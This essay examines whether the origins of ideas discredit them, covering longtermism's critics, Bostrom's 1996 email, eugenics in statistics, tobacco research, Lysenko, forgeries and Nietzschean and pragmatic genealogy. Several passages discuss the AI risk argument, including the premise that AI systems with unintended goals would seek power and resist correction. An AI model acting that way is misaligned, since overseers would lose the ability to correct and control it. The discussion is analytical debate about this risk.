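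Finally, it matters which part of the AI risk argument the attitudes affect. Torres objects to the movement's preoccupation with IQ and maintains that intelligence is too complex to reduce to one number. Even if that is true, the evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable would still hold, because it comes from the tasks they can complete. The criticism is a stronger objection to the idea that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale and that whatever is at the top will be good at everything.

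### From past harms to future ones

Between 1909 and 1979, California sterilised about 20,000 people against their will. Any movement that resembles the eugenics movement behind those sterilisations is cause for concern. Torres thinks that if powerful people put longtermism into practice, the results would be much the same as those the old eugenicists wanted, including a more entrenched white supremacy.

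Whether past harm predicts future harm depends on whether its causes are still present. The harm in California required officials who thought some people unfit to have children and a state willing to coerce them. A critic therefore needs evidence about coercion and power as well as about attitudes. Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) discusses protecting civilisation from dangerous technologies by making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, so that officials could intervene before a disaster. Grba worries that such proposals, which have nothing to do with heredity, could inspire authoritarian governments. Someone who fears what longtermists would do with power can learn more from Bostrom's paper than from the history of eugenics.

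The movements' record so far is mixed. Brennan finds little sign that anyone has acted on the most alarming thought experiments, and notes that much of what Torres objects to is ordinary activity such as raising funds, taking part in government and advising people on how to talk to journalists. But Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, was sentenced to 25 years in prison in 2024 for cryptocurrency fraud. Brennan replies that other effective altruists condemned the fraud and that every large movement includes people who do evil things. This is true, but it would be more useful to know whether effective altruism has had more of them than other movements of its size.

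Some longtermists are more conciliatory, granting that their ideas have troubling precedents and that people should be wary when a largely white, male and Western group proposes to fix the world. They say they know this history and are trying not to repeat it, much as Alexander wrote in 2017 that rationalists had "noticed the skulls" left by earlier movements like theirs. Knowing about such dangers helps, but anyone can claim to know about them, and Alexander is also one of the people Torres quotes on dysgenics. A movement's actions are better evidence than its statements. Longtermists can point to colleagues who still give to the global poor, while critics can point to people and money that have moved from global poverty to AI.

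None of this makes the AI risk argument less likely to be sound, and some of it could make it more likely. If Gebru and Torres are right, the people building the most powerful systems care little about those they harm and use the language of safety to avoid responsibility. Anyone who believes that has another reason to think people might fail to stop a dangerous system in time.

### From a proponent's record to less trust

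A person's record is a good reason to trust their claim less if the claim depends on their word or judgement and the record bears on their honesty or competence on that subject. A history of fraud counts against a man's account of his finances but not against his proof of a theorem, which other people can check.

Critics should meet the same standard. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Torres of quoting selectively. Torres portrays Bostrom as thinking that disasters short of an existential catastrophe hardly matter, but the post cites a passage in which Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard the collapse of civilisation, too, as unimaginably bad. If the accusation is fair, readers should check Torres's quotations before relying on them, but they would have no reason to ignore those that are accurate.

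Readers should also notice when several critics rely on the same source. Grba writes that some of effective altruism's most respected members express or tolerate racist and ableist attitudes, citing Torres. Someone who has already read Torres should not become more confident in the claim after reading Grba.

### Bostrom's email

In 1996, when Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student in London, he wrote in an email to the Extropians' mailing list that Black people are more stupid than white people. He said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and he used a racial slur to show how he expected others to hear it. He later helped found the study of existential risk. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in April 2024.

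Torres found the email and confirmed it with someone who had been on the thread. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* reported that in January 2023, after learning that somebody was going through the archive, Bostrom published the email himself with an apology. Readers therefore do not need to trust Torres to accept the quotation as authentic.

In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom calls his old email disgusting and says it "does not accurately represent my views, then or now". He attributes some of the disparities in cognitive capacity to unequal access to education, nutrients and health care. He says the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups is outside his expertise, and he leaves that debate to others. He says he does not support eugenics as people commonly understand it, but favours wide parental choice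 about genetic screening and some enhancements.

Many readers were not satisfied. Torres concluded that Bostrom probably still believes that white people are more intelligent. *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, which shared the letter on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says it reads as though he might still hold such views to some degree. Oxford investigated, and in August 2023 it told Bostrom that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that the apology was sincere. The investigators had presumably heard more from him than his readers, though a university has an interest in clearing its own professor.

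Bostrom's 2023 apology is hard to reconcile with his 1996 email. In the email he wrote that he thought the sentence about race was true, and in the apology he wrote that the email did not represent his views even then. Perhaps he was disavowing only the slur and the tone. But he did not say that the claim about race was false, so a reader would still be unsure what he believed about it.

If the least charitable reading is correct, it would affect his arguments about AI to very different degrees, depending on how much each relies on his judgement.

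In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how a machine far more capable than people might take over the world. Grba objects that software designed to pursue one goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This is the right kind of objection because it would apply whoever had written the book. But it does not address the third premise of the AI risk argument, that power would be useful to a system as a means to whatever goal it had. Grba also complains that Bostrom calls superintelligence obviously plausible without explaining how it would come about. Readers in 2014 who also found it plausible may have been relying partly on his judgement, but readers today have measurements of what AI systems can do.

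Some of his claims are arithmetic. In a passage that Torres quotes, Bostrom supposes a 1 per cent chance that the future could contain 10⁵² digital lives. He says that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. Anyone can check this:

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

That is 10²¹ times a billion, so his figure of a hundred billion (10¹¹) is too low by a factor of ten billion. The mistake doesn't affect his point, and a reader can find it without judging his character.

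Two of the inputs, 10⁵² and 1 per cent, are guesses about a future nobody can inspect. A third, that a possible digital life counts as much as an actual human one, is a moral judgement. Someone who adopted these numbers because a distinguished Oxford philosopher proposed them was trusting him a great deal, and a record of contempt for some people is relevant to whether he is a good guide to whose lives matter. They would do better not to take their values from him in the first place.

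Bostrom's remarks about intelligence and fertility depend most on the reader's trust. In 2002, he wrote that there seemed to be a negative correlation "in some places", without saying where. Torres reports that the 2017 chapter supported a similar claim with three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which argued that earlier studies had missed the trend partly because they left out non-white people. A reader who doesn't know this literature has to trust that Bostrom and Sandberg chose fairly from it, and because the 1996 email is about the same subject, she has good reason not to. The AI risk argument doesn't depend on whether they were right.

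## Ideas that survived bad origins and ideas their origins rightly discredited

Before Bostrom, Ronald Fisher also worried that clever people have too few children. Fisher, one of the main founders of modern statistics, argued in 1930 that civilisations decline because their ablest families are the least fertile. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021) report in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* that later data did not support the simple inverse relation between IQ and fertility that he assumed. But scientists still plan drug trials and crop experiments using methods he worked out in the same period. Both the theory of decline and the statistics came from a committed eugenicist, so his eugenics can't explain why only the statistics lasted.

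*Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics saw the paper by Bodmer and colleagues as a defence of Fisher. That is no reason to doubt this particular finding, which counts against Fisher, because people who wanted to defend him would have had no motive to invent it.

### Statistics and eugenics

Fisher built on the work of two other eugenicists. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", devised regression and correlation in the 1880s while he was studying heredity. In 1896 his protégé Karl Pearson gave correlation its usual formula:

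r = covariance of x and y / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

The correlation coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and it is high when things with a large x also tend to have a large y. Clayton (2024), in *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, argues that the measure suited eugenicists because it only describes data but people are tempted to infer causes from it. Eugenicists could therefore present selective breeding as a necessary conclusion from the data.

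The mathematics doesn't depend on any of this. Regression uses the method of least squares, which Gauss and Legendre had developed by the early nineteenth century (*Orthogonal and Linear Regressions and Pencils of Confocal Quadrics*, 2022). According to *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021), Pearson and his colleague Udny Yule found that much of Gauss's mathematics applied directly to correlation. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) notes that the astronomer Jacobus Kapteyn produced an "astronomical" version of the correlation coefficient in 1912. Anyone can check the proofs, and people interested only in astronomy have reason to use the results.

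Pearson did make mistakes, and *Karl Pearson's Theoretical Errors and the Advances They Inspired* (Stigler, 2008) examines two of them. One concerned his chi-square test, which measures how far observations depart from a theory's predictions. Fisher explained how to use the test correctly. His belief in eugenics didn't stop him from finding a fellow eugenicist's mathematical error, but both men were much less critical of claims about heredity that they wanted to believe.

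In 1904, Pearson compared about 4,000 pairs of siblings. Nautilus' *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics* recounts that he found roughly the same correlation for eye colour as for qualities such as "vivacity" and "introspection", and concluded that people inherit temperament just as they inherit eye colour. But siblings usually share a home as well as parents, so two equal correlations can have different causes. Clayton's more general objection is that eugenicists made claims about interventions, such as what would happen if the state sterilised some people or improved the housing of others. Pearson had only observed people as they were, so his correlations could not show what those interventions would do.

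Some of the eugenicists' categories were unsound. Aylward and colleagues report that the geneticist Reginald Punnett told a eugenics congress in 1912 that people inherit "feeble-mindedness" in a strictly Mendelian way, as peas inherit their colour. The label covered people whose difficulties had many causes, so there was no single trait for them to inherit. The following year, Parliament passed an act that let the authorities confine people with this label indefinitely.

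Someone who knows this history has good reason to look for eugenic assumptions in how a study sorts people or explains differences between them, but no reason to recalculate the correlation between rainfall and wheat yields. University College London removed the names of Galton and Pearson from its buildings in 2020, but its researchers continued to use Pearson's coefficient.

### Smoking and lung cancer

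Nazi Germany had the strongest anti-smoking movement in the world. Proctor (1996), in *The anti-tobacco campaign of the Nazis*, connects the movement with the regime's pursuit of racial and bodily purity, but also credits it with the most refined tobacco research of its time. In 1943 two German researchers, Schairer and Schöniger, found that lung cancer patients were more likely to be moderate or heavy smokers. *Lung cancer and tobacco consumption* (2013) compares their work with a similar study from 1939. Maarten Boudry recounts on the Blog of the APA that Hitler detested smoking and gave his own money to an institute that researched its dangers. A cautious reader in 1945 might have suspected that German scientists would have reported that smoking was harmful even if it wasn't.

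Then five studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer in men appeared within nine months of 1950. The largest British one was by Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, who wanted to explain why recorded deaths from the disease in England and Wales had risen from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. They compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who had other diseases. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the cancer patients:

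(647 / 2) / (622 / 27) ≈ 14

Doll and Hill were both smokers. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) reports that they had expected to blame road tarring and vehicle exhaust for lung cancer. Evarts Graham, who co-wrote the largest American study, smoked heavily and at first saw no need for it. He quit smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957. Wishful thinking would have led these men to the opposite conclusion, so their work could not be suspected on the same grounds as the German work.

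Other researchers used different methods. Doll and Hill followed 40,701 British doctors, and Ernest Wynder, Graham's co-author, painted tobacco tar on mice and produced tumours in about half of them. By 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General had 25 studies like those of 1950 and seven that had followed people over time. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes how the committee dismissed two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths. The company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and had not recorded which workers smoked. Those faults would have made the studies unreliable whoever had paid for them.

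People who sold or enjoyed cigarettes continued to find the Nazi connection useful. When German states were planning smoke-free laws for 2008, some opponents compared the treatment of smokers to the persecution of the Jews. Some researchers think such associations help explain Germany's weak tobacco control. But *Inhaling Democracy* describes how the tobacco industry fought the Nazi campaigns to protect its sales and then lobbied the new West German government, so commercial pressure may explain much of this weakness.

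### A priest's theory of the universe

Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed in 1927 that the universe is expanding, and in 1931 that it began as a single "primeval atom". Astronomers soon accepted the expansion, according to *Georges Lemaitre and the Foundations of Big Bang Cosmology* (2020), but they were suspicious of the idea that the universe had a beginning.

*The Rise of Big Bang Models, from Myth to Theory and Observations* (2007) quotes the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who called the notion of a beginning "repugnant", and Einstein, who thought Lemaître's primeval atom was "inspired by the Christian dogma of creation". Einstein also made the much better objection that the idea had no physical justification, and Lemaître himself knew that observations had not yet confirmed it.

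In 1951, Pope Pius XII welcomed the new cosmology in a speech. *Big Bang Cosmology and Religious Thought* (2023) recounts that Lemaître feared astronomers would think he had devised the theory to defend his faith. In 1952 he went to the Vatican and persuaded the Pope's advisers that Pius should not mention the theory in an address to astronomers.

The main rival was the steady-state theory, in which new matter appears continuously as the universe expands, so it has no beginning. One of its inventors, Fred Hoyle, was hostile to religion, and a critic could have said that atheism inspired his theory. The origin stories of the two theories would not have helped anyone decide which was true.

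In 1965, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, two radio astronomers at Bell Labs, reported faint microwave radiation coming from every direction. They had been trying to get rid of unexplained noise in their antenna. A hot, dense early universe would have left such radiation behind, and the steady-state theory had no good explanation for it. Most cosmologists then accepted some version of Lemaître's idea that the universe had a beginning. Any religious hopes Lemaître had as a priest could not have affected the noise in the antenna.

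### What it cost to reject true ideas

Scientists' suspicion of Lemaître did little damage because they were free to keep arguing. Governments did far more damage when they rejected theories because of their origins.

Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, campaigned for a "German physics" without relativity, which they dismissed as abstract and Jewish, even though British astronomers had found during an eclipse in 1919 that the sun bends starlight by roughly the amount Einstein predicted. After 1933 the Nazis drove Jewish physicists out of the universities, including Max Born and Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work on the American atomic bomb. In 1939, the University of Munich gave one of Germany's most important chairs of theoretical physics to Wilhelm Müller, an engineer who rejected the modern theory.

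The Nazi regime itself did not consistently judge ideas by their origins. In 1937, an SS newspaper attacked Werner Heisenberg, who was not Jewish, as a "white Jew" for defending Einstein's physics. Heinrich Himmler cleared him a year later and advised him to separate research results from the researcher's personal and political attitudes when he lectured. This advice is close to the distinction drawn by Reichenbach, whom the regime had driven into exile. *Conspiracy theories, science denial, and smallpox* describes a similar inconsistency in medicine, where Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, promoted a natural alternative to "Jewish-Marxist" academic medicine while the state went on vaccinating most of the population.

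In the Soviet Union, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko held that crops could pass on characteristics they had acquired from their surroundings. He and his allies denounced Mendelian genetics as bourgeois and linked it to fascism. In August 1948, Lysenko had the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences condemn it. Stalin approved the condemnation, although he had doubted part of Lysenko's argument when he edited the speech beforehand. Where the draft said that all science has a class character, Stalin laughed in the margin and asked whether that included mathematics.

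Thousands of biologists lost their posts. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov, who had built one of the world's great seed collections and had opposed Lysenko, had already died in prison in 1943. Soviet geneticists could not work openly again until the mid-1960s. By then, biologists elsewhere had discovered the structure of DNA and started to decipher the genetic code. In 1965, a commission inspected the records of Lysenko's experimental farm and found that his claims about its cattle did not hold up.

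Lysenko's allies were partly right about where genetics came from. Arthur Balfour and Punnett, the first two presidents of Britain's Genetical Society, both had ties to the eugenics movement. But Lysenko's allies had no reason to think these ties affected how peas inherit their colour. Genetics later provided some of the best arguments against racism. Bodmer and colleagues explain that populations differ in how common particular gene variants are, which rules out the idea of a pure race.

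### Forgeries and invented data

Sometimes an object or document counts as evidence only if it came from where people say it did. In those cases, a critic can discredit the evidence just by showing that it came from somewhere else.

*The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* first appeared in a St Petersburg newspaper in 1903. It was presented as a record of Jewish leaders plotting to rule the world. In 1921, Philip Graves of *The Times* showed that its author had copied much of it from a French satire of 1864, in which Machiavelli and Montesquieu discuss the methods of Napoleon III. The satire does not mention a Jewish plot. The historian Norman Cohn later traced about two-fifths of the *Protocols* to the satire.

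Henry Ford, who publicised the *Protocols* in the United States, said that they fitted in with what was going on. He was claiming to have independent evidence for the plot they described, but what he saw going on looked like evidence only to someone who already believed in the plot. The plot was very improbable to begin with and only the document supported it, so a reader who stopped trusting the document had no reason left to take the plot seriously.

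Piltdown Man was a scientific forgery. In 1912, Charles Dawson, an English solicitor and amateur collector, presented a human-like skull with an ape-like jaw, which he said came from a gravel bed in Sussex. Many British scientists took it as proof that our ancestors developed large brains before human-like jaws. This made it harder for them to accept the Taung child, a real fossil from South Africa with a small brain and human-like teeth. In 1953, researchers used chemical tests and microscopes to show that the jaw came from a modern ape and that someone had filed down the teeth and stained the bones.

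A second find from a nearby site had won over several doubters, but Dawson had reported that one too. Suppose a scientist had been 90 per cent confident that Dawson was honest, and thought an honest man had a 5 per cent chance of finding a second specimen of such a rare creature, while a forger had a 50 per cent chance of producing one. The second find should have cut her confidence in his honesty to about 47 per cent (0.045 / 0.095). Repeating a result supports it only if the repetition could have failed, so it matters that different people repeat it in different ways.

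The psychologist Cyril Burt studied identical twins raised apart to measure how far people inherit intelligence. He reported on 21 pairs in 1955 and 53 pairs in 1966, and both times the correlation between the twins' IQs was 0.771. In the 1970s, the psychologist Leon Kamin pointed out that the figure was unlikely to stay the same to three decimal places while the sample more than doubled. A journalist then failed to find two of the assistants Burt had credited. In 1979, Burt's biographer, Leslie Hearnshaw, concluded that Burt had invented data. Some later writers defended him, arguing that he was careless or that the assistants had existed, but nobody can use the figures with confidence on either account.

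Burt also supported eugenics, but that is not what discredited his data. Those data were worthless, yet his correlation turned out to be about right. In 1990, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues in Minnesota reported correlations of around 0.7 for twins who had grown up apart. Psychologists still argue about what such figures mean, partly because adoption agencies tend to place separated twins in similar homes, but they no longer have to rely on Burt's data.

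### Reviews by authors with tobacco money

The tobacco industry rarely needed to forge anything. It could pay people to summarise the evidence, and their summaries looked much like anyone else's.

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. They recorded each review's conclusion and whether any of its authors had links with the tobacco industry.

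| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| With industry links | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without industry links | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Barnes and Bero also considered each article's quality, topic and year of publication, and whether it was peer reviewed, but only the authors' affiliation predicted the conclusion. After adjusting for the other factors, the odds that a review would find passive smoking harmless were 88 times as high if an author had industry links, though with so few reviews the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 477.

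Passive smoking does cause lung cancer, so the table shows how often each group wrongly concluded that it was harmless. If a reader began 50 per cent confident that it was harmless, hearing this from an author with industry links should have raised her confidence to at most 52 per cent (1 / 1.94), even if such authors would always have called it harmless had that been true. The same conclusion from an author without links could have raised it to as much as 88 per cent (1 / 1.13).

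The affiliations alone do not show how this happened, since the industry may have hired people who already doubted the danger. But its internal documents, which later became public, show that it sometimes influenced what researchers wrote. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how Philip Morris executives persuaded the author of a review to change his conclusion that secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. He wrote instead that its role was "less well established". He disclosed the company's funding but not the extent of its involvement. Other medical papers had cited the review at least 19 times by 2004.

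Industry money does not make a result false. James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat published a paper in 2003 that found little harm from passive smoking in a large group of Californians. The American Cancer Society called it a tobacco industry study. Enstrom replies in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* that the industry had no part in conducting, writing or publishing the study, and that the society itself had supplied the data. The more useful criticism, which readers could weigh without deciding whom to trust, was that participants had joined in 1959, when smoke was almost everywhere, so it was hard to tell who had avoided it.

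### Where the AI risk argument fits

In each of these cases, the origin mattered while people had to take the source's word for something, and it stopped mattering once others reached the same result independently. Nobody can expose the AI risk argument as a forgery, as happened with the *Protocols*, because its premises do not depend on a document being genuine. But some of the evidence for those premises comes from companies' accounts of their private tests, which readers have to trust much as psychologists trusted Burt about his twins.

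The evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable is most like the evidence on smoking, because many groups can measure capability, including some that would prefer a different result. But the smoking studies used patients, healthy doctors and mice, so a single flaw could not have biased them all. Most measurements of AI come from giving systems tasks with checkable answers, so a weakness in that method could affect many of them at once.

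The premise that systems with unintended goals would tend to acquire resources and resist correction is closer to the primeval atom before 1965. Critics have a plausible story about why its supporters find it attractive, and the premise has a theoretical case and limited observations behind it. Einstein's complaint about the physics is therefore a better model for critics than his complaint about the dogma. Astronomers could take their time looking for remains of the early universe, but nobody can yet observe a system far more capable than people, and waiting to observe one could be dangerous if the premise is true. Researchers can experiment on present systems instead, as Wynder used mice in place of smokers, but Wynder already had data on people.

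Someone who rejects the AI risk argument because transhumanists developed it makes the same inference Lysenko did, though a critic who publishes an essay isn't using state power as he was. A company that dismisses an objection because the person who raised it dislikes technology makes the same mistake.

Critics who suspect that money has shaped what people write about AI could follow Barnes and Bero. They could collect reviews of the evidence on catastrophic risk, have the quality graded by people who do not know who wrote them, and compare the conclusions with the sources of funding. The funders would have to include philanthropists who support AI safety as well as companies that sell AI. But Barnes and Bero's figures are damning because independent research has settled that passive smoking is harmful. The risk from AI is not settled, so a large gap between reviews with different funders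 would show that something had swayed at least one group without showing which. Experiments would help more if their results could contradict what the researchers expect, as Doll and Hill's did when they looked for one cause of lung cancer and found another. For AI, sceptics would test for power-seeking, and worried researchers would test the methods meant to prevent it.

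## Histories that undermine and histories that support: Nietzsche to Bernard Williams

Later evidence can settle whether smoking causes cancer, whatever prompted the first studies. It is much less clear what would settle whether compassion deserves the praise people give it, so philosophers who write histories of morality have to say what those histories could prove. The best-known such history is Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), also known in English as *The Genealogy of Morals*, and scholars still disagree about what he thought it proved.

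### Nietzsche's three essays

Nietzsche was replying to a simpler history of morality by Paul Rée. According to Rée, people first praised unselfish acts because they were useful, then forgot the reason and came to feel that such acts were good in themselves. Nietzsche's first essay argues instead that nobles and warriors were the first to use the word "good", and that they applied it to themselves. "Bad" was an afterthought for everyone beneath them. Priests and the oppressed resented the nobles but were too weak to fight them, so they took revenge by changing the values. They called the nobles "evil" and the poor, the weak and the humble "good". Nietzsche calls this the slave revolt in morality, and thinks it succeeded so completely that modern Europeans no longer notice it.

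The second essay is about guilt. The German word *Schuld* means both "guilt" and "debt", and Nietzsche thinks the moral idea grew out of the commercial one. He traces bad conscience to the move into settled societies. People who had lived by fighting and hunting could no longer act on their cruel instincts, so they turned those instincts against themselves.

In the third essay, Nietzsche asks why people admire poverty, chastity and self-denial. He answers that people can bear suffering only if it has a point, and that priests gave it one by teaching people that they suffered because they were guilty. This made them suffer more but gave them something to aim at, and Nietzsche concludes that "man will wish *Nothingness* rather than not wish *at all*".

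Nietzsche's story is thin as history. The British philosopher Bernard Williams remarked that it contains "some vaguely situated masters and slaves" and a change that has something to do with Jews or Christians. Nietzsche in fact says, in repellent language, that the Jews began the revolt, though he ridicules the antisemites of his day in the same book. He offers little evidence that a historian would accept, so it matters a great deal how much his criticism of morality depends on the story's accuracy.

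### Why a thing's origin is not its purpose

In the twelfth section of the second essay, Nietzsche argues that the origin of a thing and its present use are entirely separate matters, because whoever gains control of a practice puts it to new uses. He says earlier historians of punishment missed this. They noticed that punishment deters people, and concluded that somebody had invented it as a deterrent. He lists eleven purposes that punishment has served, including compensating the victim, celebrating the defeat of an enemy and helping people to remember the rules. He thinks the procedures are older than any of these purposes, and that nobody can now say definitely why we punish.

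This warning seems to count against his own book. Prescott-Couch (2023), in *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, points out that Nietzsche judges morality by its present character and future effects, yet also insists that morality has changed a great deal. If he is right on both points, it is hard to see why he needed the history. Suppose an employer cares only about how well job candidates will work from now on, and thinks past skill is a poor guide to present skill. She would waste her time investigating which of them used to be incompetent, especially if she could test them.

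### What Nietzsche's history is supposed to show

Interpreters who think Nietzsche was debunking morality say its history matters because it bears on whether our moral beliefs are true or justified.

Brian Leiter, an American philosopher, reads the book as part of a case against moral facts. If priestly resentment and other psychological causes can explain why people have moral beliefs, we do not need to suppose that there are moral facts. This fits Nietzsche's claim in *Beyond Good and Evil* that there are "absolutely no moral phenomena, only a moral interpretation of the phenomena", and his statement elsewhere that he denies morality as he denies alchemy. But Prescott-Couch objects that Rée's history, which Nietzsche was eager to refute, would have served this purpose just as well, since it doesn't mention moral facts either. The argument would also undermine the nobles' values as much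 as the slaves', although Nietzsche plainly thinks the slaves' values are worse.

Peter Kail defends a more modest debunking reading, in which learning the causes of our moral beliefs destabilises them, so that we need a further justification. Vengeful priests do not seem a reliable source of moral insight, and Nietzsche scorns people who believe things out of habit, saying that they are Christians in the way that people born in wine country are wine-drinkers. But the nobles' values came from self-flattery, which is no more reliable. Kail's reading is also hard to combine with Leiter's, because a process can miss the moral truth only if there is one, and Leiter's Nietzsche denies that there is.

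Raymond Geuss thinks Nietzsche's target is what Christians believe about their own history. Christians suppose that their values come from God's love and that conscience is God's voice. Nietzsche tells them that Christian love grew out of hatred "as its crown", and that conscience is cruelty turned inwards. On this reading, Srinivasan explains, Christians who accepted the story would predictably lose faith in their values. The reading fits the first two essays well, but it implies that the story could trouble only people whose values depend on a belief about where those values came from. A secular doctor who values compassion because it relieves suffering could accept Nietzsche's whole history and still value compassion.

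Srinivasan herself thinks that Nietzsche is mainly interested in what moral values do to people. His preface calls for a critique of moral values in which "*the value of these values*" is in question, and asks whether morality might be to blame if humanity never achieves the power and splendour it is capable of. On her reading, his complaint is that modern morality tames the few people who could achieve great things, and that it spread partly for that reason. He was fairly indifferent to whether it is true. Prescott-Couch quotes his remark about Christian morality that "it is not error as error that horrifies me at this sight".

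Srinivasan can also explain why the warning about origins and purposes doesn't undermine the book's own argument. A genealogy traces how a set of values was introduced and why it lasted, and the reasons it lasted may show what it does now. Michel Foucault took this interest in the effects of ideas from Nietzsche. Srinivasan also thinks the book has a practical lesson, because the slaves won by redescribing things, for instance calling weakness "goodness" and cowardice "patience". Other people can do the same, as feminists did when they argued that a husband who forces his wife to have sex is committing rape.

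Prescott-Couch agrees that Nietzsche's main question is about the value of values, and suggests three ways history could help to answer it. First, the history may matter to the people Nietzsche is criticising, even if it doesn't matter to him. A king who claims to rule by divine right loses that claim if his dynasty began with a successful bandit, though he might still have a good claim to rule because he keeps the peace. Second, history may show the present more clearly, because people can be more honest about the motives of the dead. Third, it may reveal that our values come from several sources and conflict with one another. Nietzsche thought modern Europeans had inherited parts of both moralities and were torn between them. This could be true even if modern morality as a whole looks nothing like either of its ancestors.

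The preface makes it hard to treat the question of the value of our values as secondary, so the debunking readings probably explain at most part of what Nietzsche was doing. The choice of reading affects how one can answer him. An independent justification for one's values could answer Kail's version but not Srinivasan's, because a justified belief can still do harm.

### How a history can support an idea

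A vindicatory genealogy strengthens our attachment to what it explains. In *Nietzsche's English Genealogy of Truthfulness*, Queloz (2021) finds one in Nietzsche's own early essay *On Truth and Lie*, where Nietzsche imagined prehistoric situations in which people would have needed to be truthful.

Other philosophers have used this method more systematically. *Purity and Practical Reason* (Smyth, 2023) traces it to David Hume's explanation of property and names Edward Craig and Bernard Williams as its most prominent practitioners. Craig and Williams imagine a simplified human community, which they call a state of nature, and ask what its members would need.

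In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Craig asks why people have a concept of knowledge at all, when they could just talk about true beliefs.

1. People need true beliefs in order to act successfully. If a person wants to cross a river, it helps to know where the water is shallow.
2. Nobody can find out everything for herself, so she has to rely on other people. Someone who crossed yesterday can tell her about the river.
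3. Some people are better sources than others, so she needs to pick out good informants. A good informant is someone who is available, is likely to be right about the question, and has some feature by which she can recognise this, such as wet boots.
4. Other people need informants too, at other times and for other purposes. It is useful to be able to recommend someone to a stranger who may have much more at stake, so the community comes to care about who is reliable enough for almost anyone's purposes.
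5. As a result, the concept gradually becomes independent of what any particular inquirer can recognise or use. People can then say that a thief knows where the money is, though he will never tell anyone and nobody suspects him.

The last concept is close to our concept of knowledge. The derivation explains why a lucky guess is not knowledge, since nobody would want to recommend a guesser. It supports the concept by showing that creatures who depend on each other for information have good reason to want something like it.

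In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams begins with a similar community and asks why its members would value truthfulness. People in different places see different things, so they do better if they pool what they learn. Suppose each of ten foragers has a 10 per cent chance of finding food on a given day. If they share their discoveries, each will know of food on about 65 per cent of days (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The pool is useful only if its members take the trouble to find out what is true, which Williams calls Accuracy, and tell others what they really believe, which he calls Sincerity.

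But a forager who finds a small berry bush does best by keeping quiet about it, as long as the others continue to report what they find. If everyone reasons this way, each is back to a 10 per cent chance. Williams concludes that the pool would not last if people valued Sincerity only when it benefited them. They need to value it for its own sake, and to be able to make sense of doing so, for instance by connecting it with trust and honour. Queloz (2018), in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, calls this "self-effacing functionality", because the practice is useful only if people do not engage in it for its usefulness.

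Williams then uses real history, including that of ancient Greece and eighteenth-century France, to explain how different societies developed these basic qualities into more demanding ideals. His account of why truthfulness is useful also gives us reason to keep valuing it for itself. He is arguing against the view that once we see its usefulness, we should stop thinking it has any value of its own.

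Queloz (2021), in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, argues that Hume, the young Nietzsche, Craig, Williams and Miranda Fricker belong to one tradition, which he calls pragmatic genealogy. He compares the method to an archaeologist working out the purpose of a mysterious relic by imagining the lives of the people who used it. He concentrates on genealogies that defend our ideas by tracing them to genuine needs, but allows that the same method could expose an idea that serves objectionable interests.

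### What an imagined history can prove

The obvious objection is that nobody lived in Craig's or Williams's state of nature. A story about how people might have come to value truthfulness is not evidence of how they did, and we could probably invent an equally plausible one in which chiefs taught their subjects to be truthful to make them easier to control.

The philosopher Nicholas Smyth adds that even an accurate history might be irrelevant, a problem he calls continuity failure. A practice may have met a need under the conditions in which it arose, but those conditions may no longer exist. This is close to Nietzsche's warning about punishment.

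Queloz replies that we should read Craig and Williams as making claims about the present. The needs in their stories come from facts about people that have not changed. We still see only a small part of the world, rely on others for the rest, and have to decide whom to believe. If this is right, the concept of knowledge is useful to us whatever happened in prehistory. The imagined community makes this easier to see because it leaves out the concept's other uses.

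But then it is not clear why we need the story. Fricker, who once used the method herself, now thinks we could study a typical present-day case directly, such as one person asking another for information, and explain other cases as variations on it. *From Paradigm-Based Explanation to Pragmatic Genealogy* (Queloz) defends the story against this suggestion. The story seems most useful for practices like truthfulness, whose usefulness is hard to see because participants don't think of them as useful. It shows why people with certain needs would come to value the practice in a way that hides those needs.

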